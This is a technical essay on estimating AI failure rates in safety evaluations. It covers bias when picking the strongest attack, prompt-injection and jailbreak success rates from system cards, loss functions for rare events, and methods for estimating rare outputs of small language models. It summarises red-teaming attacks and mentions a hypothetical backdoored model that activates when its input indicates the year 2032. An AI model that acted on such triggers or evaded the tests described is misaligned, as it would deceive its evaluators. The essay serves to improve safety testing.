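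*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a newer version of the method reduced bias and gave better interval coverage than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. The evidence comes from simulations and from data at Meta, where researchers can estimate the distribution of true effects from large numbers of earlier results. A red team with ten new attacks has much less data for estimating that distribution.

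### Why the best attack's rate has no unbiased estimator

A retest gives an unbiased estimate of the selected attack's failure rate, but on average it underestimates the best attack's rate whenever the evaluator might have selected a weaker one. With a fixed number of trials, no estimator is unbiased for the best attack's rate. As with failures within k attempts, the average of any estimator is a polynomial in the true rates. A polynomial's graph is smooth, so it can't match the maximum of two rates, which has a corner where the rates are equal. If one attack's rate stays at 10% while the other's rises from zero, for example, the maximum stays at 10% until the rates are equal and then rises with the second rate.

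van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, analyses the two most common estimators of such a maximum. One is the highest observed rate, which he proves is never too low on average. For M attacks, its bias is at most

√[(M − 1)/M × (sum of the variances of the M observed rates)].

For ten attacks with a true rate of 10% and 20 trials each, this limit on the bias is 20 percentage points, while the actual bias is 11. The variance of the highest observed rate is at most the sum of the individual variances. Both limits shrink to zero as the number of trials per attack grows, so the estimator is consistent.

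The other estimator is cross-validation. It divides the trials of each attack into parts, selects an attack using some of the parts, and estimates that attack's rate from the others. It then repeats this with the parts in different roles and averages the results. Each estimate is unbiased for the selected attack, which is at most as strong as the best one, so the average is never too high in expectation. It is too low if there is any chance of selecting a weaker attack. Van Hasselt notes that some researchers have mistakenly called cross-validation unbiased, perhaps because each estimate it averages is unbiased for its own attack.

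Which estimator is better depends on the true rates, which the evaluator doesn't know.

| Average estimate, ten attacks with 20 trials each | All attacks at 10% | One at 30%, nine at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack's true rate | 10% | 30% |
| Highest observed rate | 21.2% | 31.3% |
| Cross-validation, two halves | 10% | 21.5% |
| Cross-validation, one trial held out at a time | 10% | about 25% |

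If all the attacks are equally strong, cross-validation is unbiased because it can't select the wrong one, while the highest observed rate is most biased. If one attack is much stronger than the others, the highest observed rate is nearly right on average, but the cross-validation estimate is far too low.

Van Hasselt found the same reversal in simulations of estimating the highest click rate among many online advertisements. The true rates ranged from 2% to 5%, and 300,000 visitors each saw one advertisement. The highest observed rate was the most accurate estimator he tried when there were 30 advertisements, but the least accurate when there were 3,000 and each was seen by only 100 visitors. He recommends computing both kinds of estimate and trusting them more if they are close. He warns against simply averaging them, because one can be heavily biased while the other is nearly right.

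Bayesian estimates of the maximum can also be too high. Van Hasselt gives an example with two variables that each have a true rate of 50% and two trials, in which a Bayesian estimate with a uniform starting assumption averages 0.658. He puts the average of the highest observed rate at 21/32, or 0.656, and concludes that the Bayesian estimate is more biased. The correct average is 11/16, or 0.688, so the Bayesian estimate is slightly less biased in his example. His conclusion holds for the ten attacks with a true rate of 10%, where the Bayesian estimate with the uniform assumption averages about 30%, compared with 21% for the highest observed rate. Assuming that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for each of ten attacks implies that the best of them probably succeeds about 91% of the time.

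### Attacks outside the set

Even a perfect estimate of the selected attack's rate is only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. The selected attack can't be stronger than the best attack in the set, and an attacker may have others the evaluator never thought of. More trials bring a consistent estimator closer to the best rate in the set, but they give no information about attacks outside it. An upper confidence bound from a retest doesn't account for those attacks either, since it covers only chance variation in the trials of one attack.

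A comparison published by OpenAI shows how large the gap can be. Human red-teamers and GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained, both tried to make GPT-5.1 follow malicious instructions hidden in content it was processing, in scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't been trained on. The humans found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%. Rerunning the human attacks would have measured their success rates more precisely, but it couldn't have revealed the attacks that only GPT-Red found. The 84% is also a lower bound, because GPT-Red may have missed attacks too.

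An evaluator can at least check whether the search can find known weaknesses. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the evaluator runs the same attack procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur also finds that almost no evaluations report the resulting success rate. A high success rate on the reference model still wouldn't rule out a new kind of weakness in the system under test.

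### What system cards report

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. In July 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reported several tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. These are the results with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

| Setting | How the attacks were developed | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
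|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated attacker tuned on the same scenarios with earlier models | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | Automated attacker tuned on the same scenarios | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | Professional red-teamers | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

The success rate over all attempts is an average, so the rate in one scenario can be much higher. In the computer-use test, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), but all 15 were in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. In the browser test, about 48 successes came from 11 scenarios with ten attempts each, a rate of roughly 43% in those scenarios. That figure is somewhat too high as a forecast, because it includes only scenarios where at least one attempt worked. Anthropic's tables don't show a separate retest of the most successful attacks.

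Anthropic also used a benchmark with a fixed list of 1,130 attacks from a public red-teaming competition, selected because they worked against many models. Claude Opus 5 failed on 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. Running a fixed list on a new model is a kind of retest, since the new model's results didn't affect which attacks were selected. The card says that results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable, because that model was one of the competition's targets.

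Fresh trials would not solve this problem for Gemini. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of a large pool of prompts, and fail on those prompts every time, but the two sets of prompts are unrelated. If an evaluator keeps only the prompts that break the first model, that model will fail on 100% of them in every retest, while the second will fail on 10%. Retesting removes the effect of luck in the original trials, but the prompts are still selected for the weaknesses of the model used to choose them.

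OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training. OpenAI used attacker models to create a fixed set of prompts that would break earlier GPT models. The card says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on these prompts are expected for that reason. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in the same way, part of the difference comes from how the prompts were selected.

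OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed set from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. This helps show whether Astra has learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on, but it doesn't make the comparison with the older models fair. The card also reports tests with adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to the model's answers. A model passes these tests only if it withstands all k attempts in the attacker's budget, so the estimand is the chance of at least one failure in k attempts.

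OpenAI's evaluations hub describes a metric that scores a model's safety against only the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. Suppose there are 30 techniques, each with a 10% chance of success, and the evaluator tries each one once per prompt. The three most successful techniques for a prompt will have an average observed success rate of 79%. Trying each technique several times and then retesting the top three would show how much of that rate was due to luck.

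Repeated attempts can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, without using any jailbreak. When they sampled 50 responses per request at a setting that makes the output more random, 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. On the same model, an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method, which used a similar number of attempts, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

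News reports often leave out how an attack was selected. In 2025, reports gave attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes these as results for very strong attacks on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, while VentureBeat attributes them to adaptive attacks in coding environments. These descriptions imply different estimands, because adaptive attackers can change their approach after each attempt, which isn't possible in a benchmark with fixed attacks.

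VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment succeeded. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate, but only if the attempts were independent. Kaur warns against counting the steps of an adaptive campaign as separate trials. If all 200 attempts belonged to one campaign, the evaluator would have a single trial of that attacker, and the 95% upper bound on the attacker's chance of success would be 95%.

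## Which property to require when underestimates cost more

A developer may delay a safe system if its estimated failure rate is too high, or release a dangerous one to the public if the estimate is too low. Neither unbiasedness nor consistency gives more weight to one of these errors than the other. There are still good arguments for both properties, and the strength of each argument depends on how the estimate will be used.

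### Averaging many evaluations

Unbiasedness is most valuable when somebody averages many estimates. Suppose a regulator receives reports on 1,000 systems, each with a true failure rate of 1% and each tested 20 times. The average of the observed rates has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, so it will be very close to 1%. If the reports instead give the smoothed estimate, (K + 1)/(n + 2), the average will be about 5.5%, and adding more systems won't bring it closer to 1%.

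The regulator could avoid this problem by asking for the counts, since 200 failures in 20,000 trials are easy to interpret. Unbiasedness matters more when only the estimates are available, but the regulator needs all of them. If developers publish only the evaluations that found at least one failure, the observed rates also average about 5.5%.

An unbiased estimator can still use the evaluator's beliefs. *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) studies agents in games where some of the luck has known probabilities, such as the draw of a card, and other influences are unknown, such as an opponent's reasoning. Zinkevich and colleagues describe every estimator that remains unbiased whatever the unknown influences are, then use a belief about those influences to choose the one with the lowest variance. The estimate is optimal if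 the belief is correct and, as they point out, still unbiased if it is wrong. They report a dramatic reduction in variance for poker. Reducing variance matters most when trials are slow, and Davidson notes in *The Baseline Approach to Agent Evaluation* that plain sampling can need a prohibitive number of samples for slow-acting agents.

The same idea works when an evaluator draws test tasks at random. Suppose half the tasks in a large pool are hard, and the evaluator believes that the system fails on 19% of hard tasks and 1% of easy ones. If 13 of the 20 tasks drawn are hard, the evaluator corrects for the excess by subtracting 18 × (13/20 − 1/2), or 2.7 percentage points, from the observed failure rate. This correction averages zero over repeated draws, so it adds no bias even if the belief is wrong. If the belief is right, the correction reduces the variance of the estimate by 9%. If the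 system actually fails on 10% of both kinds of task, the correction increases the variance by 9%.

These gains are modest because most of the variation in a pass-or-fail result remains after the evaluator accounts for the difficulty of the task.

### What more trials can buy

An evaluator with a consistent estimator can always improve accuracy by running more trials. With an inconsistent one, extra trials may only narrow the interval around the wrong number, as happened with the judge's false alarms and with the product of stage rates when the agent had a shortcut. Asking what number a method would give after unlimited trials can therefore reveal an error that doesn't appear in any standard error.

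As a formal requirement, however, consistency excludes almost nothing, since even the million-trial rule satisfies it.

An inconsistent estimator can also be more accurate than a consistent one at realistic sample sizes. Suppose a method always gives exactly three times the true rate, p. Its root-mean-square error is 2p, while that of the observed rate after n trials is about √(p/n) when failures are rare. The observed rate is more accurate only after about 1/(4p) trials, which is 25 trials if p is 1% but 250 million if p is one in a billion.

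### Unbiased under which model?

Some applied statisticians object to treating an unbiased estimate as the safe default. An estimator is unbiased if its average over datasets from an assumed model equals the true value. Real studies have nonrandom samples, measurement errors and relationships that differ from the model's, so their estimates are never exactly unbiased. These statisticians argue that the choice is between estimators with different biases, so it makes little sense to give up much accuracy for unbiasedness, which none of them has.

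Evaluators of AI systems can often avoid much of this objection by drawing test cases at random. If a random number generator draws the cases from a fixed list, the observed rate is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on that list, however the failures are distributed, and no model of the system is needed. Random drawing doesn't correct for a judge's mistakes, users whose requests differ from the list, or a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

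Attackers are harder to fit into such a design. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating a red team as a process that produces inputs and asking how likely it is to find a catastrophic one, even if it usually finds none. An evaluator can get an unbiased estimate of an automated attacker's success rate by rerunning it with fresh random seeds. But nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers, so the objection still applies to the success rate of real attackers.

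### One decision from one evaluation

A developer deciding whether to release a system usually has one evaluation with few trials, and no other estimates to average with its result. The developer could ignore both unbiasedness and consistency and choose the estimate with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose each percentage point of underestimation is 19 times as bad as a point of overestimation. Raising the reported rate slightly then reduces the loss by 19 units if the true rate is higher and increases it by one unit if the true rate is lower. These effects balance on average when the true rate has a 1 in 20 chance of being higher than the reported rate, so the best rate to report is the 95th percentile of the Bayesian posterior distribution. After 20 trials without a failure, that is 13.3% if every rate was equally plausible beforehand. If both errors are equally bad per point, the best rate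 to report is the posterior median, 3.2%. If the loss is the squared error, it is the posterior mean, 4.5%.

Often the developer cares about the consequences of release rather than the accuracy of the report. Suppose each use of a system is worth $1 and each failure costs $100, so release is worthwhile if the failure rate p is below 1%. Expected harm is proportional to p, so only the mean of p matters. After 20 trials without a failure, the uniform starting assumption gives a mean of 4.5%, and the developer should withhold the system. An evaluator who expected rare failures and used (K + 0.1)/(n + 2) would get 0.45% from the same trials and release it, so the decision here depends on the starting assumption.

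An upper confidence bound avoids that dependence, but it requires many trials and can reject a system that meets the requirement. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and a system with a failure rate of 0.1% will fail that test 26% of the time.

Coverage alone isn't enough either. A rule that always gives an upper bound of 100% always covers the true failure rate but, much like the million-trial rule, is useless. The evaluator needs a bound that is valid and reasonably tight, which usually requires more trials or a stronger assumption.

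An upper bound on the failure rate seems the better choice for a fixed safety limit, because a developer can't meet the limit by assuming that failures are rare. Expected loss is more informative when a decision involves weighing harms against benefits, but the evaluator should check whether a different reasonable starting assumption would reverse the decision.

### Penalties for estimates ten times too low or too high

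Researchers who compare estimators of rare failures also have to choose how much each error costs. Let T be the estimate and p the true rate. Four losses are in use:

- Squared error is (T − p)².
- Log-squared error is (log₁₀ T − log₁₀ p)², which measures errors in powers of ten.
- Itakura–Saito loss is p/T − ln(p/T) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate.
- Shifted-power loss is p^(α−2) ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with the integral running from p to T.

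Parulekar and Liu introduced the shifted-power loss in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The parameter α controls how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate. A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor p^(α−2) keeps the penalty for an error of a given ratio about the same whether p is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. When ε is zero and α is 2, the loss equals the Itakura–Saito loss.

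If an estimate is ten times too low, p/T is 10 and the Itakura–Saito loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. If it is ten times too high, p/T is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. The other penalties come from the same kind of calculation, with ε small enough to ignore unless the estimate is zero.

| Loss | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.81p² | 81p² | p² |
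| Log-squared error | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.70 | 1.40 | infinite |
| Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | finite |
| Shifted-power, α = 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 | finite |
| Shifted-power, α = 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 | finite |

Squared error penalises the overestimate 100 times as much as the underestimate, which is the opposite of what a cautious evaluator wants. Setting α to 3 exactly reverses that ratio. An evaluator can also choose the ratio and solve for α. For example, an α of about 2.24 penalises a tenfold underestimate ten times as much as a tenfold overestimate.

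The loss for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε. With α = 1.5 and the value of ε that Parulekar and Liu used, that loss is about 30 if the true rate is one in a billion and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000. Equal ratios of the estimate to the true rate therefore give equal losses only when the estimate is above zero.

A loss that penalises underestimates more doesn't necessarily reward exaggeration. Suppose an evaluator thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. Reporting the mean, 5 × 10⁻⁶, minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss, as it does under squared error. Under log-squared error the best report is 10⁻⁷. Under the shifted-power loss it is 10⁻⁷ when α is 1.5 and almost 10⁻⁵ when α is 3, because the factor p^(α−2) gives the two possible rates different weights. An uncertain evaluator can therefore lower the expected shifted-power loss by reporting something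 other than the mean. Parulekar and Liu's argument that this factor creates no incentive to misreport holds only if the evaluator knows the rate.

### Rare outputs from small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up a test in which the true probabilities were known fairly well. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each input was a random sequence of tokens from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish text fragments or Python code. A "failure" occurred when the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next. The models always chose the highest-ranked token, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

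Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. For each model and distribution, they selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would nearly always give zero. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Hilton (2025) explained that such small probabilities matter because they can rise a lot when the inputs change.

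Two of the methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of individual input tokens that tended to increase the model's score for the target. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk towards high-scoring inputs, so it could also find combinations of tokens that raised the score together.

The main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works with activations, the numbers a model computes internally. It splits each input's final activations into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would make the model choose the target token.

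QLD is unbiased only if the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose each part equals 3 on 0.5% of inputs, −3 on another 0.5% and zero on the rest, and the two are never nonzero on the same input. They are then uncorrelated but dependent. A failure that requires their sum to be 6 never happens, yet QLD would estimate its probability as 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000, and more inputs wouldn't remove this error.

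Wu and Hilton found that both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than fitting a normal distribution to the model's scores. The normal fit was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. But they scored the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first replaced every estimate T with aT^c + b, where b turned zeros into small positive numbers. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the loss, leaving out one token at a time to limit overfitting. Choosing these constants required the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have, and the adjusted estimates were no longer unbiased.

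Despite these results, Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation-based methods because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Hilton's talk describes a more worrying case, a model that behaves normally until its input convincingly indicates that the year is 2032. Testers would have to create such an input to trigger the change, whereas a method that examined the model's internal structure might detect the condition without one.

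The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, illustrates such a method with a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, multiplying gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. This again assumes that the features are independent, and a common cause could make the true probability far higher. The Center acknowledged that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, and Hilton said the same of the language-model experiments in 2025.

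### Rankings that reverse with the loss

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison in 2026 without adjusting the estimates to fit the true probabilities. They also corrected an error in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results. Importance sampling now did much worse. For the rarest tokens, it often found no input that produced the target, so its estimate was zero. Importance sampling can be unbiased even if it often gives zero, as in the earlier example of a failure mode that the test rarely drew.

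Their own method applies adaptive multilevel splitting to activations, using the variant that makes small random changes to each copy. It first records the final activations from 65,536 inputs and fits a heavy-tailed distribution, which gives extreme values a relatively high probability. The splitting then starts with 2,000 sets of activations, scores each by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest competitor, and keeps roughly the top 40% in each round.

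At 40% per round, reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. No actual input has to produce the target, so the method rarely gives an estimate of zero. QLD also usually avoided zeros, but it generally overestimated the probabilities, especially the smallest ones. The splitting estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token.

The next table gives the average shifted-power losses over the eight input distributions. The importance-sampling column shows whichever of the two methods did better.

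| Loss and model | Importance sampling | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5, one layer | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| α = 1.5, two layers | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| α = 1.5, four layers | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| α = 2, one layer | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| α = 2, two layers | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| α = 2, four layers | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting does best when the loss penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally, although Parulekar and Liu treat the two-layer result as a tie. When the loss penalizes underestimates more, QLD does best. The older losses show the same pattern, with splitting best under log-squared error and QLD best under Itakura–Saito. At α = 2, an estimate 1,000 times too low has a loss of about 990, while one 1,000 times too high has a loss of only 5.9. A few severe underestimates can therefore outweigh hundreds of better estimates.

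Parulekar and Liu conclude that QLD, which usually overestimates, may be better for auditing catastrophic risks, while splitting may be better for an evaluator worried about false alarms. This is reasonable as a comparison of average losses, but it doesn't make QLD's estimates safe upper bounds. On the hexadecimal inputs, QLD's average loss for the two-layer model was about 14,600. Overestimates add far too little loss to produce such an average, so at least one of its estimates must have been either zero or more than 14,000 times too low.

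None of the methods was very accurate. An average loss of 17 at α = 1.5 is what an evaluator would get if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110. Because the test included only probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, someone who always reported 10⁻⁷ would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. Their loss would be at most 16.2 per token, less than any average in the top half of the table. At α = 2, always reporting 10⁻⁵ would give a loss of at most 8.2, and only QLD on the one-layer model has a lower average. So a heavy penalty on underestimates can favor a high number that contains no information about the model. Constant guesses aren't a practical alternative, because an evaluator wouldn't know the range in advance and a constant can't show which outputs are riskier.

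In its ideal form, splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the probability under the fitted distribution, which can differ greatly from the probability under real inputs. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model. One of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low with the distribution they had chosen, and 11 were with a normal distribution, which has much thinner tails. Longer runs would only make the estimate of the probability under the fitted distribution more precise.

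Repeating the estimation doesn't reveal the problem either. Parulekar and Liu ran both activation-based methods five times on each of 264 targets. The typical standard deviation between splitting runs was at most 0.1 powers of ten, while the standard deviation of the errors across tokens was 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten. An evaluator who computed a standard error from the repeated runs would be far too confident in the estimate.

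The true probabilities were also estimated with error. At a failure probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four failures on average, for a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest recorded failures, splitting no longer beat QLD for every model at α = 1.5. It still did better for all three models on targets with 50 to 200 recorded failures, so noise in the true values doesn't explain all of its advantage.

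The comparison also didn't give the methods equal computing time. Splitting took roughly 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD, and three to seven times as long as importance sampling. All the evidence comes from models with at most four layers, random token sequences and failures defined by a single token, so it is a weak guide to how accurately these methods would estimate the chance that a modern agent causes serious harm over a long task.

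### Accepting estimates within a tolerance

Evaluators could also decide in advance how much error they can accept. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, propose this for methods that estimate a model's accuracy from a small number of labelled examples. They compared random sampling with active testing, which chooses the examples expected to be most informative. They ran each method 100 times at each labelling budget so they could measure its average error.

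Two common criteria, root-mean-square error and a significance test for bias, favoured different methods in 22 of 30 comparisons. Root-mean-square error combines bias and variance, so an estimator with a persistent bias can still score well if its variance is low. The significance test, however, can reject an estimator with a tiny bias if its variance is low enough.

Zhu and colleagues instead use two one-sided tests. With N repetitions, an estimator passes if

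|average error| + t·s/√N < tolerance,

where s is the standard deviation of its estimates and t is about 1.66 for 100 repetitions at the usual 5% level. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, the root-mean-square error with 80 labels was 4.2 percentage points for active testing and 4.6 for random sampling. The reported significance levels imply that nearly all of the 4.2 points was a constant bias, while the average error of random sampling was only about 0.1 points. Random sampling therefore passes with a tolerance of one point and active testing doesn't.

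But a single random-sampling estimate is still typically wrong by 4.6 points. The test divides s by √N, which gives the uncertainty in the average error, so with enough repetitions even a very noisy estimator will pass if its bias is small. Zhu and colleagues also describe an automatic way to set the tolerance, which adds the same term, t·s/√N, to a chosen margin. The term then appears on both sides and cancels, so an estimator passes whenever its average error is below the margin, regardless of its variance, and the method in effect tests whether the estimator is approximately unbiased.

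For a release decision, a tolerance should apply to individual evaluations, and it can apply to underestimates alone. One could require, for example, that an estimate seldom fall below a third of the true rate. If the true rate is 5% and the evaluator plans 100 trials, the observed rate falls below a third of the true rate in 3.7% of evaluations. If the evaluator instead continues until the fifth failure, which also takes 100 trials on average, Haldane's estimate falls that low in less than 1% of evaluations. Evaluators can calculate or simulate such figures for a range of possible rates before running any trials.

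### Matching the estimate to the design and the decision

The table lists an estimate and a 95% upper bound for each design. The bounds assume independent trials and correct scoring. S is the total number of trials when testing stops at the m-th failure, and c is the number of failures in n trials of one request.

| Design | Decision | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed n, to be averaged with other evaluations | Tracking average failure rates | K/n | Exact bound from K failures in n trials |
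| Fixed n, one system | Release under a fixed safety limit | K/n, for information only | Exact bound; about 3/n if K is zero |
| Stop at the first failure, on trial N | Finding the rough size of p | 0.69/N | Bound for N − 1 trials without a failure |
| Stop at the m-th failure, with m at least 2 | Comparing failure rates by their ratio | (m − 1)/(S − 1) | Exact bound from m − 1 failures in S − 1 trials |
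| k attempts per request, n at least k | Comparing defences over many requests | Subset estimator, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) | For one request, the bound on p put into 1 − (1 − p)^k |
| k attempts per request, n below k | Planning for persistent attackers | Anchored Beta forecast, with other models as a check | Same formula, often close to 100% |
| A predictor chooses the trials | Measuring a rare failure rate in ordinary use | Weighted average, with some trials from ordinary use | Exact bound from the ordinary trials alone |
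| Successive stages | Judging whether a rare outcome is possible | Product of stage rates, as an estimate of a lower limit | Exact bound from complete runs |
| Strongest of several attacks | Checking whether a fix worked | Observed rate in a fresh retest | Exact bound, for that attack only |
| Rare output, with access to activations | Choosing which outputs to investigate | Splitting or QLD, depending on the cost of false alarms | Exact bound from ordinary trials |
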